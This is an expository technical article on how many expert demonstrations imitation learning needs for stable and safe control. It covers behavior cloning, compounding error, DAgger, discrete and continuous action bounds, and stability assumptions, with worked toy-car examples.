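# How many demonstrations imitation learning needs for stable and safe control

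## The imitation problem and its two errors

Imitation learning trains a controller from recordings of an expert. A person drives a car along a road, or moves a robot arm by remote control, while a computer logs the sensor readings and the person's actions. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that maps sensor readings to actions. The method is attractive when a behavior is easier to show than to specify. For example, nobody has to define a numerical reward for a good grasp, and the robot does not have to learn to grasp by trial and error.

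Once the fitted rule controls the car, its own actions determine which situations come up. A slight steering mistake puts the car somewhere the person never drove. The recordings contain no examples from there, so the next mistake may be larger. The number of recordings an engineer must collect depends heavily on whether such mistakes fade or build up.

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a neural network to steer a modified Chevy van using about five minutes of watching a human driver. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to get back to it, so Pomerleau generated the missing examples in software. The program shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 meters to the side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back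 in each case. This worked, but it required knowing the camera's geometry and having at least a simple model of how steering moves a van.

### States, actions and policies

Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$, meaning everything about the car that matters for what happens next, such as its position, heading and speed. The action $u_t$ is what the driver does at that step, here the steering. The dynamics $f$ give the next state:

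$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

A policy $\pi$ maps the current state $x$ to an action $u$. The expert follows a policy $\pi^\star$, and the learner tries to produce a policy $\hat\pi$ that behaves like it. A demonstration is one recorded expert trajectory $(x_1,u_1,\dots,x_H,u_H)$, where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations, each starting from a state drawn at random from a distribution $D$.

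Behavior cloning is the plainest way to use this data. It treats the recorded pairs as an ordinary regression problem and picks, from a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the one that fits best:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big\|\pi(x^i_t)-u^i_t\big\|^2 .$$

With a finite set of actions (left, straight, right), one would count disagreements instead of squaring distances. In either case, the algorithm never controls the car during training.

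The policy controls the car in a feedback loop. It reads the state, acts, and then reads the new state that its action helped to produce. Control engineers call this closed-loop operation. In open-loop operation, the car follows a fixed sequence of steering commands without reading the state.

### On-expert error and execution error

One can ask how good $\hat\pi$ is in two ways, and the answers can differ enormously. In the first, the expert drives. At every state on the expert's path one compares the action that $\hat\pi$ would have taken with the action the expert took. This is the on-expert error:

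$$R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big\|\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^\star(x_t)\big\| .$$

In the second, $\hat\pi$ drives, and one compares what the run costs with what the expert's run costs. This is the execution error:

$$R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}c(x_t,u_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}c(x_t,u_t)\Big].$$

The subscript on each expectation $\mathbb{E}$ indicates which policy chooses the actions. Both definitions follow *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), which mostly uses a root-mean-square version of the first. The paper assumes that the cost $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the state and action do, so a small deviation can raise the cost only slightly.

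Other papers measure execution differently. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) adds up the squared distances between learner and expert trajectories that start from the same state. It caps each step's contribution at 1 so that a few diverging trajectories cannot dominate the average. A small total implies a small gap in cost. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) compares actions, as the on-expert error does, but at the states the learner visits. Whether the error is measured at the learner's states or the expert's matters more than whether it compares costs, distances or actions.

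Compounding error is the growth of the execution error relative to the on-expert error as $H$ lengthens.

### Why supervised learning controls only the first

The usual guarantee for supervised learning assumes that the examples a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training examples. The on-expert error satisfies this assumption by definition, because it is measured on states from fresh expert runs. It therefore falls with more demonstrations, and Zhang and colleagues summarize the typical rate as $n^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

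The assumption fails for the execution error. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ meets over a run, and let $\ell(x,\pi)$ be the loss of $\pi$ at state $x$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares the two objectives. Behavior cloning minimizes $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_{\pi^\star}}[\ell(x,\pi)]$, whereas a policy that has to drive needs a small $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(x,\pi)]$. In the second expression, both the loss and the state distribution depend on the policy. Changing the policy therefore changes the states on which one should judge it, and without a model of the dynamics, the only way to sample those states is to run the policy. The difference between $d_{\pi^\star}$ and $d_{\hat\pi}$ is the closed-loop distribution shift.

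More data of the same kind may not help with this error. Ross and colleagues trained a steering controller for a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. More laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none contained a recovery. When the expert instead labeled the states the learner had driven into, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of training.

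Recent measurements on robots support this. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) measured the shift in robot air hockey, where the expert, or teacher, was a trained network. At the 95th percentile, the student's trajectories lay 16.8 times farther from the training data than the teacher's. In a separate run, a student trained only on the teacher's trajectories saved 67.1% of shots in tests without blackouts. One round of correction by the teacher raised that to 98.7%.

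*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the two errors directly. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of one task, picking up a ball with a low-cost arm and dropping it into a basket, and ran them 930 times in total. Within each kind, policies trained on more demonstrations had a lower error on held-out demonstrations and succeeded more often. Across kinds, the relationship reversed, and the policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. Part of that reversal is an artifact, because Cowling measured the error over 24 steps for some policies and over as many as 100 for others. But two policies, both measured over 50 steps, had almost equal errors after training on 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11) and succeeded in 38% and 73% of their runs.

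The most common failure was that the arm never left its rest position, which ended 96% of the runs of the policy with the lowest held-out error. A held-out set of demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Dimmer light than in the recordings explains some of it. It is not compounding error, because an arm that never starts has no small mistake to amplify. Cowling's results are good evidence that a policy can have low on-expert error and still be useless, but they don't show how fast errors grow with $H$.

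A policy's inputs can also widen the gap. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) discusses policies that receive their own previous actions as an input. In the recordings, the last action predicts the next one so well that the held-out error is very low. When the learner drives, the last action is its own, mistakes included, so the policy relies on an input whose distribution has changed.

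### A car with one number for a state

Let $x_t$ be the car's distance in meters from the center of the lane, and let steering move the car sideways by $u_t$, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$. The expert steers by $\pi^\star(x)=-0.5\,x$, which halves any deviation at each step. Suppose every demonstration starts exactly in the center. Then the expert never leaves it, so every recorded pair is $x=0$, $u=0$.

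Now let the learner come away with the policy $\hat\pi(x)=k\,x+0.01$. The 0.01 is a small bias from an imperfect fit, and $k$ is the learned reaction to being off center. On the expert's states the action error is 0.01 per step whatever $k$ is, because $k$ multiplies zero. When the learner drives, the deviation follows

$$x_{t+1}=(1+k)\,x_t+0.01 .$$

If $k=-0.5$, as for the expert, the loop multiplies each deviation by 0.5, and the total error approaches $0.01\,(1+0.5+0.25+\dots)=0.02$ meters. If $k=0.1$, the loop multiplies each deviation by 1.1, and after 50 steps the car is $0.01\cdot(1.1^{50}-1)/0.1\approx 11.6$ meters from the center. If $k=0$, the learner ignores its position and the bias accumulates.

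| Learned reaction $k$ | Loop multiplies deviations by | On-expert error per step | Deviation after 50 steps | Deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The expert, the car and the on-expert error are the same in all three rows. The rows differ only in the learner's reaction to states that no demonstration contains, which is the gap Pomerleau filled with shifted images. (A real car would hit something long before 1,378 meters, which is one reason theorists cap the cost.)

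The table also implies how many more demonstrations each learner needs for a longer run. Suppose that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ while $k$ stays constant, because more recordings from the center of the lane carry no information about $k$. To keep the final deviation within a fixed tolerance over 100 steps instead of 50, the first learner needs no additional demonstrations, the second needs twice as many, and the third needs about 118 times as many.

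### Counting demonstrations

Sample complexity makes this count precise. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the execution error and a probability $\delta$ of ending up with an unlucky set of demonstrations. The sample complexity is the smallest $n$ that meets the tolerance with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$n(\varepsilon,\delta)=\min\Big\{n:\ \Pr\big[R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi_n)\le\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta\Big\},$$

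where $\hat\pi_n$ is the policy learned from $n$ demonstrations. The requirement has to hold for every expert and every dynamics in some stated class, because an algorithm that happened to guess the right policy for one car would otherwise need no data at all. An upper bound exhibits an algorithm for which a given $n$ is enough. A lower bound shows that with fewer demonstrations every algorithm of a certain kind fails on some member of the class. Some papers bound the average error over datasets and leave $\delta$ out.

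Each demonstration counts as one whole trajectory. A 1,000-step trajectory contains 1,000 state-action pairs, but each state depends on the one before. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, because of this dependence, the standard bound on average per-step error does not improve as trajectories get longer. They also assume, as most researchers in this area do, that the class $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, so enough data could in principle identify it.

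Knowing the dynamics can completely change how many demonstrations a learner needs. A learner that knows the toy car obeys $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ can compute the multiplier $1+k$ for each candidate policy and reject those with a multiplier above 1 before the car moves. Simchowitz and colleagues note that, in general, a learner that knows the dynamics and knows that the expert stabilizes them can avoid compounding error by searching only among stabilizing policies, though the search may require a lot of computation. Tu and colleagues assume the dynamics are known, while Simchowitz and colleagues assume they are unknown, and their negative results depend on that assumption.

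Access to the expert also matters. In offline, or non-interactive, imitation, the learner gets only its $n$ recordings. In online imitation, the learner can drive, and the expert then labels the states it reached. Ross and colleagues did this in the kart experiment, using an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Such labeling addresses the cause of the distribution shift, but it requires an available expert and lets a half-trained policy drive, which is hard to arrange safely on a real road. Spencer and colleagues study an intermediate setting, where the learner has a simulator but no further access to the expert.

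A stability guarantee means that the effect of a disturbance on the trajectory fades, as in the first row of the table. A safety guarantee means that the trajectory stays out of a forbidden region, such as the oncoming lane, either always or with a stated probability.

For both, the question is whether $n$ is independent of $H$, grows polynomially with it, or grows exponentially when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ stay fixed. Published results include all three. Foster and colleagues prove bounds for behavior cloning that do not depend on $H$, provided the loss is suitable, the total reward of a run stays within a fixed range, and the policy class is not too complex. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the error from rounding continuous actions to a finite set grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy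 is smooth in a probabilistic sense. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems that are stable both with and without the expert's feedback, but on which every smooth deterministic learned policy can have an execution error exponentially larger than its on-expert error.

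## How the horizon enters when actions are discrete

Suppose the car has only three actions: left, straight and right. At each step the learner's action either matches the expert's or it doesn't, and until the first mismatch the learner is exactly where the expert would have been. Nearly all the bounds for discrete actions use this fact.

Most of them use a model called a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine only the probability of each possible next state. The learner incurs a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Several papers use rewards instead, and a reward of 1 minus the cost gives the same results. In this literature, $\epsilon$ denotes the probability of a mistake, so this section uses $\tau$ for the tolerance on the execution error, which was $\varepsilon$ in the previous section.

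### One mistake and the rest of the run

Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that, at step $t$ of an expert run, the learner would choose a different action from the expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps. This is the on-expert error per step, measured by disagreements instead of distances. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the execution error can grow with the square of the horizon, up to order $\epsilon H^2$.

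To derive the bound, let the expert and the learner start in the same state and meet the same random events. Their runs are identical until the learner's first mistake, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. Now assume the worst about what follows. The learner never gets back on track and pays 1 at each of the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, where the expert would have paid nothing. Adding up over $t$ gives

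$$R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\ \le\ H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\ =\ \epsilon H^2 .$$

One factor of $H$ arises because the learner can make a mistake at any of the $H$ steps, and the other because a single mistake can make up to $H$ steps worse.

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $H=100$, the learner would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's states. The bound on its extra cost is $0.001\times 100^2=10$, out of a maximum of 100. The second inequality is a little loose because it assigns the same extra cost to a mistake at step 99 as to one at step 1. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, the expected extra cost in the worst system is about 4.9. Doubling $H$ to 200 raises it to about 18.8, nearly four times as much.

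The quadratic growth does occur in an example that Ross and colleagues attribute to Kääriäinen, where a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and 100 items, the formula they give comes to about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if every input were correct.

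The bound takes $\epsilon$ as given, so it doesn't establish how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach that $\epsilon$, or whether a better algorithm could avoid the squared horizon. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behavior cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration on the hard example in Ross and Bagnell's paper.

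### Corrections from the expert

The derivation assumed that the learner never recovers from its first mistake. DAgger, the algorithm from the kart experiment, collects expert actions at the states the learner reaches, so that the learner can learn to recover.

1. The expert drives, and the algorithm fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The current policy drives for $H$ steps. Optionally, the expert takes over at randomly chosen steps, less often in each round.
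3. The expert labels every state on that run with the action it would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these labeled states to all the earlier data and fits the next policy to the whole set.
5. After $N$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation data.

The optional takeovers keep a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that later policies will never visit. According to Ross and colleagues, the version without them often works best.

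The guarantee has two parts. Suppose for now that a policy makes mistakes with average probability $\epsilon$ at the states that it visits itself. Let $\mu$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Consider a run that the learner drives for $t$ steps and the expert finishes, and another in which the expert takes over one step earlier. They differ in a single decision, so their expected costs differ by at most $\mu$ times the mistake probability at that step. Moving the handover from the start of the run to its end, one step at a time, adds up $H$ such differences:

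$$R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \mu H\epsilon .$$

An expert is recoverable when $\mu$ is small compared with $H$. If a wrong turn adds at most five steps' worth of cost before the expert returns the car to its lane, then $\mu=5$, and the bound in the running example falls from 10 to 0.5. If one wrong turn can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ is of order $H$ and the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

To make $\epsilon$ small at the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues borrow from online learning, the theory of making repeated predictions when the loss keeps changing. Each round of DAgger supplies a new loss, which is the errors a policy would make on the states from that round. If the loss is strongly convex, refitting to all the data so far is a no-regret strategy. That means its average loss over $N$ rounds exceeds $\epsilon_N$, the loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight, by an amount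 that shrinks roughly as $1/N$. Each round's loss is measured on the states that round's own policy reached (apart from the expert's takeovers), so at least one of the $N$ policies must do about as well on its own states as the best fixed policy does on all the collected states.

With about $\mu H$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and unlimited runs per round, the execution error is at most $\mu H\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof requires on the order of $\mu^2H^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds, though Ross and colleagues think a finer analysis could reduce this. So the error bound becomes linear in the horizon, but the expert has to label more runs as the horizon grows. If the policy class cannot fit the expert's corrections, $\epsilon_N$ stays large regardless of the number of rounds, and so does the bound.

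### States that no demonstration visits

Rajaraman and colleagues derived minimax bounds, which describe the error of the best algorithm on the problem that is worst for it. They studied the tabular case, with a finite set $S$ of states and no assumption that similar states call for similar actions. The expert may also act differently at different steps, so seeing its action in a state at step 3 doesn't help predict its action in the same state at step 4.

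When the expert is deterministic, behavior cloning copies the recorded action wherever it has one, so it can make a mistake only at a state that no demonstration visited at that step. If the expert is in a particular state at step $t$ with probability $p$, all $n$ demonstrations miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the state contributes at most $p(1-p)^n$ to the expected mistake probability. This product is small if $p is large, because some demonstration almost certainly covers the state, or if $p$ is tiny, because the state rarely comes up. It never exceeds $1/(en)$, where $e\approx 2.718$. Summing over all states gives $\epsilon\le |S|/(en)$, and the quadratic bound then gives an execution error of order $|S|H^2/n$.

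Rajaraman and colleagues construct a system that gives the matching lower bound. All but two of its states are rare, each with starting probability $1/(n+1)$, the value of $p$ that maximizes $p(1-p)^n$. One common state has the remaining probability, and no run starts in the last state, $b$. Whenever the learner takes the expert's action, the system draws a new state at random from the same distribution. Any other action leads to $b$, which has no exit and earns no reward.

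When no demonstration reached a rare state at a given step, the learner does not know what the expert would do there. It also cannot work out the expert's action from its consequences, because it has never seen where the actions lead from that state. It has to guess, and a wrong guess ruins the rest of the run.

Suppose there are 12 states, two actions and 999 demonstrations. Each of the ten rare states has probability 0.001, and a given one is missing from the data at a given step with probability 0.37. The learner meets an unfamiliar state with probability 0.0037 per step and guesses wrong there half the time. Over 100 steps it loses about 9 of the 100 possible units of reward. More demonstrations would quickly reduce the loss on this particular system, but the lower bound allows a different worst-case system for each $n$, with rare states that become less likely as $n$ grows.

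Being able to query the expert does not help the learner here. In the active setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, the learner runs $n$ episodes itself and may ask for the expert's action at each state it reaches. If it ignores the answer, it falls into $b$ and learns nothing more in that episode. It does best to follow the expert at every step, which produces the same data as $n$ demonstrations. This is consistent with the guarantee for DAgger, because one wrong action in this system can ruin the whole run, so $\mu$ is of order $H$. Rajaraman and colleagues caution that such a worst-case result does not make behavior cloning the better method on the more structured problems that occur in practice.

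If the expert acts at random, the learner can copy the expert's recorded action frequencies in each state and choose uniformly where it has no records. The error in these frequencies shrinks slowly, at order $\sqrt{|A|/n}$ for $|A|$ actions. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this slow rate by coupling the learner's policy with the expert's, which means arranging their random choices to agree whenever possible. They find an expected error of order $|S|H^2\log(n)/n$, which does not depend on the number of actions.

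Knowing the dynamics does help. Many policies agree with the expert on every recorded state but differ elsewhere, and the data alone give no reason to prefer one. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can compute where each policy would lead. The algorithm MIMIC-MD splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert on every state in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state after reaching a state missing from the first half. It then chooses the remaining actions so that the learner matches those frequencies as closely as possible. Finding the exact optimum may be computationally infeasible, but an approximate one gives nearly the same guarantee.

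| Learner's information | Expert | Error at most of order | Error at least of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ demonstrations | deterministic | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/n$ | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/n$ |
| $n$ episodes with questions to the expert | deterministic | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/n$ | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/n$ |
| $n$ demonstrations | stochastic | $\lvert S\rvert H^2\log(n)/n$ | $\lvert S\rvert H^2/n$ |
| $n$ demonstrations and known dynamics | deterministic | smaller of $\lvert S\rvert H^{3/2}/n$ and $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/n}$ | $\lvert S\rvert H/n$ |

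For $H=100$, going from $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$ is a tenfold reduction, ignoring constants. Some dependence on unseen states remains even when the dynamics are known. In the last lower bound, the learner never leaves its starting state, so if no demonstration began there, it has to guess the one rewarded action for the whole run.

### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster and colleagues derive a bound that does not contain $H$ by treating a whole demonstration as a single observation. Let $q$ be the probability that the learner makes at least one mistake during a run, and let $B$ be the largest possible total cost of a run. A run without a mistake is identical to the expert's, so the execution error is at most $Bq$.

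For deterministic policies, $q$ is also the same whether the expert or the learner chooses the actions, because the two runs coincide up to the first disagreement. Closed-loop distribution shift begins only after that disagreement, when the run is already counted as a failure. We can therefore measure $q$ directly from fresh demonstrations.

How fast $q$ falls follows from a short elimination argument. A candidate policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere on a fraction $q$ of runs survives $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-q)^n\le e^{-nq}$. If the class $\Pi$ is finite, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every surviving candidate has $q\le\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, and hence

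$$R_{\text{cost}}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{B\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The log loss extends this argument to policies that assign probabilities to actions. Instead of counting disagreements, it penalizes a policy for giving low probability to what the expert did:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\pi(u^i_t\mid x^i_t).$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the inner sum measures the probability of the entire action sequence. The unknown dynamics contribute the same factor for every candidate policy, so they don't affect the comparison between policies. Minimizing the log loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole runs.

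The squared Hellinger distance measures how close the result is. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over runs, it is

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\text{runs}}\big(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q}\big)^2,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. A standard result for maximum likelihood bounds the distance between learner and expert by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the expert is deterministic, runs with a mistake have probability $q$ under the learner and zero under the expert, so they alone contribute $q$ to the distance. It follows that $R_{\text{cost}}\le Bq\le B\,D_H^2$, and the earlier bound returns with an extra factor of 2.

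The horizon therefore disappears only if neither the total cost $B$ nor the complexity of the policy class grows with $H$, and the class contains the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues' setting violates the first two conditions, and each violation contributes one factor of $H$. The cost can reach 1 per step, so $B=H$. The expert can map states to actions differently at each step, so it belongs to a class of size $|A|^{|S|H}$, and the logarithm of that size is $H|S|\log|A|$.

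| | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at most 1 | $\lvert S\rvert\log\lvert A\rvert/n$ | $\lvert S\rvert H\log\lvert A\rvert/n$ |
| Cost up to 1 per step | $\lvert S\rvert H\log\lvert A\rvert/n$ | $\lvert S\rvert H^2\log\lvert A\rvert/n$ |

The bottom right entry matches the tabular bound, apart from the factor $\log|A|$. The hard system shows why sharing helps. If the expert acts the same way at every step, each rare state appears about $H$ times as often in the data, and one sighting reveals its action for all steps. For the system to stay hard, its rare states would have to be $H$ times rarer, which lowers the error it can cause from order $|S|H^2/n$ to order $|S|H/n$.

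The choice between the two scales for cost is partly a matter of convention. Suppose the tolerance is 1% of the maximum cost, whatever that maximum is. With 50 states, three actions and $\delta=0.01$, the elimination bound gives about 6,000 demonstrations for any horizon if the policy is the same at every step. If the policy can change at each of 100 steps, the bound gives about 550,000. Sharing the policy across steps is therefore the condition that matters in practice, and most learned controllers meet it because they use one network for every step. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, which included an Atari game, the learner's loss relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon.

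Their result also weakens the case for online imitation. When the expert is deterministic and follows the same policy at every step, offline behavior cloning with the log loss achieves the linear dependence on $H$ that had seemed to require an interactive algorithm such as DAgger. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions on the policy class, online imitation cannot improve on this in the worst case.

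Stochastic experts require more demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of $\sigma^2\log|\Pi|/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the expert's total cost. Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for stochastic experts falls almost as fast as $1/n$, but it holds only on average over datasets. In a one-step task where the expert tosses a fair coin between an action with cost 0 and an action with cost 1, a learner that copies the frequencies in 100 demonstrations matches the expert's cost exactly on average. On a typical dataset, however, its expected cost is off by about 0.05 in either direction, and a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ has to account for such errors.

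### Practice without the expert

A learner may be able to practice in its environment without the expert. Practice can reveal the environment's dynamics, but not what the expert would have done. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) gives separate bounds for the number of demonstrations and the number of practice runs.

In adversarial imitation, one part of the algorithm searches for a reward function under which the expert outperforms the learner, and another part improves the learner under that reward. MB-AIL, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, also maintains a set of dynamics models that fit the practice runs almost as well as the best one. In each round it picks the policy and the model from this set that together give the highest predicted reward, then runs the policy. If the prediction was too high, the new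 run helps rule out that model.

With total reward at most 1, this method needs on the order of $\sigma^2\log|\mathcal R|/\tau^2$ demonstrations, where $\mathcal R$ is the class of candidate reward functions and $\sigma^2$ is again the variance under the expert. The corresponding term in Foster and colleagues' bound is $\log|\Pi|$. Replacing $\log|\Pi|$ with $\log|\mathcal R|$ helps when the goal is simple but the behavior that achieves it is complicated, as when a robot has to move through clutter to a fixed target. The complexity of the dynamics then affects only the number of practice runs. Neither bound contains the horizon explicitly.

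Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the amount of practice needed, which matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors when demonstrations are scarce. But the lower bound contains a factor of $e^{-n}$, which is already below 0.00005 with ten demonstrations, so the bound gives little information about how much practice a learner with a decent dataset needs.

Practice can replace most of the demonstrations, but it can take a very large number of runs. For tabular problems with a deterministic expert and total reward at most 1, Li and colleagues list the offline requirement as order $H|S|/\tau$ demonstrations, and list a 2023 method by Xu and colleagues as needing only $\sqrt H\,|S|/\tau$, together with $H|S|^2|A|/\tau^2$ practice runs. With 100 steps, 50 states, three actions and a tolerance of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the method needs 5,000 demonstrations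 instead of 50,000, but it also needs 75 million practice runs. That may be worthwhile in a simulator, but it is not feasible on a physical robot.

### Why the argument needs exact matches

The argument fails for continuous actions such as steering angles. Let the state $x$ be a number between 0 and 1, and let the expert's action be $f(x)$, where $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the action never changes by more than the state does. Suppose the demonstrations give $f$ at $n$ evenly spaced points. Every state then lies within about $1/(2n)$ of a recorded one, so copying the nearest recorded action gives an error of at most about $1/(2n)$, or 0.0005 with 1,000 points. Points drawn at random give an average error of order $1/n$.

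Between the recorded points, though, the data usually narrow $f(x)$ down only to a short interval. If the true value can lie anywhere in that interval, with no single value having positive probability, the learner has zero chance of predicting it exactly, no matter how many demonstrations it has. By the discrete standard, the learner then makes a mistake at every new state, however well it steers.

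All the bounds above then become vacuous. The quadratic bound exceeds $H$, the largest possible cost, when $\epsilon=1$, and the bound for whole runs is $B$ when $q=1$. Using the log loss does not help, because a deterministic learner gives probability zero to the expert's action if its prediction is even slightly off. Adding Gaussian noise to the learner's actions doesn't help either. The expert puts all its probability on one action, and a Gaussian gives any single action probability zero, so the Hellinger distance stays at its maximum of 2. Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that guarantees of this kind are unattainable for deterministic experts with continuous actions, whether stated in terms of 0-1 loss, Hellinger distance or total variation (the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event).

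A few special cases avoid this problem. If the expert's policy belongs to a known finite list, the elimination argument also works for continuous actions. Noise in the expert's own actions helps too. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 0.01 and means 0.001 apart have a squared Hellinger distance of only about 0.0025, but this distance grows to its maximum as the standard deviation shrinks to zero. Rounding the actions to a grid, as Cao and Xie do, makes exact matches possible again but adds a rounding error at every step.

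With discrete actions, the learner stays exactly on the expert's path until its first mistake, but with continuous actions it leaves the path at the first step, by a distance of order $1/n$. As in the toy car example, how that deviation then changes depends on how the policy and dynamics interact. Any useful bound for continuous actions therefore needs an assumption about how the dynamics carry a small deviation from one step to the next.

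## What stability means, and whose stability matters

The weakest assumption of this kind is that the dynamics and the expert's policy are Lipschitz, with constants $L_f$ and $L_\pi$. A change in the input then changes the output by at most that multiple. Start the learner and the expert in the same state. Let $\hat x_t$ and $x^\star_t$ be the states they reach, and let $\Delta(x)=\hat\pi(x)-\pi^\star(x)$ be the learner's action error at state $x$. The two actions at step $t$ differ by the learner's error plus the change in the expert's own action between the two states, so

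$$\|\hat x_{t+1}-x^\star_{t+1}\|\ \le\ L_f(1+L_\pi)\,\|\hat x_t-x^\star_t\|+L_f\,\|\Delta(\hat x_t)\| .$$

Repeating this inequality multiplies an early error by $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ at every later step. Write $G$ for the summed gap between the trajectories and $E$ for the summed action error:

$$G=\sum_{t}\|\hat x_t-x^\star_t\|,\qquad E=\sum_{t}\|\Delta(\hat x_t)\| .$$

When the constants are large, Tu and colleagues give the result as $G\lesssim(L_fL_\pi)^H E$, where $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. It is a discrete-time form of Grönwall's inequality.

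This bound is extremely pessimistic for the toy car, where $L_f=1$ and $L_\pi=0.5$, so the inequality multiplies deviations by 1.5 per step. With an action error of 0.01, it allows the car to be 12.8 million meters off course after 50 steps, while a learner with the expert's reaction $k=-0.5$ is only 2 centimeters off. The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the expert reacts to a deviation, but it doesn't reflect that the expert steers back toward the center of the lane.

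### The learner as a disturbance

Stability assumptions add that missing information by describing how a system responds to disturbances. For any policy $\pi$, let $f^{\pi}(x,v)=f(x,\pi(x)+v)$ be the closed loop in which a disturbance $v$ adds to the policy's action. Then

$$f(x,\hat\pi(x))\;=\;f\big(x,\ \pi^\star(x)+\Delta(x)\big)\;=\;f^{\pi^\star}\big(x,\Delta(x)\big).$$

The learner's run is therefore identical to one in which the expert drives and something nudges the steering by $\Delta(\hat x_t)$ at each step. If the expert's loop damps nudges, small nudges produce a small gap between the learner's run and the expert's.

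Incremental input-to-state stability is the most general way to say this precisely. Take a system $x_{t+1}=F(x_t,v_t)$ and compare a trajectory $x_t$ that receives disturbances $v_t$ with a trajectory $y_t$ that receives none. The system is stable in this sense if

$$\|x_t-y_t\|\ \le\ \beta\big(\|x_1-y_1\|,t\big)+\gamma\Big(\max_{k<t}\|v_k\|\Big)$$

for some function $\beta$ that fades to zero as $t$ grows and some increasing function $\gamma$ with $\gamma(0)=0$. The word "incremental" means that the definition compares two trajectories. Ordinary input-to-state stability bounds the distance to a fixed resting point, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, an imitator generally has to follow a trajectory instead of settling at a point.

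*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) uses a local version of stability, which has to hold only for starting states close to a nominal one. A real driver is more likely to meet this condition, since they can correct a half-meter drift but may not be able to get out of a ditch.

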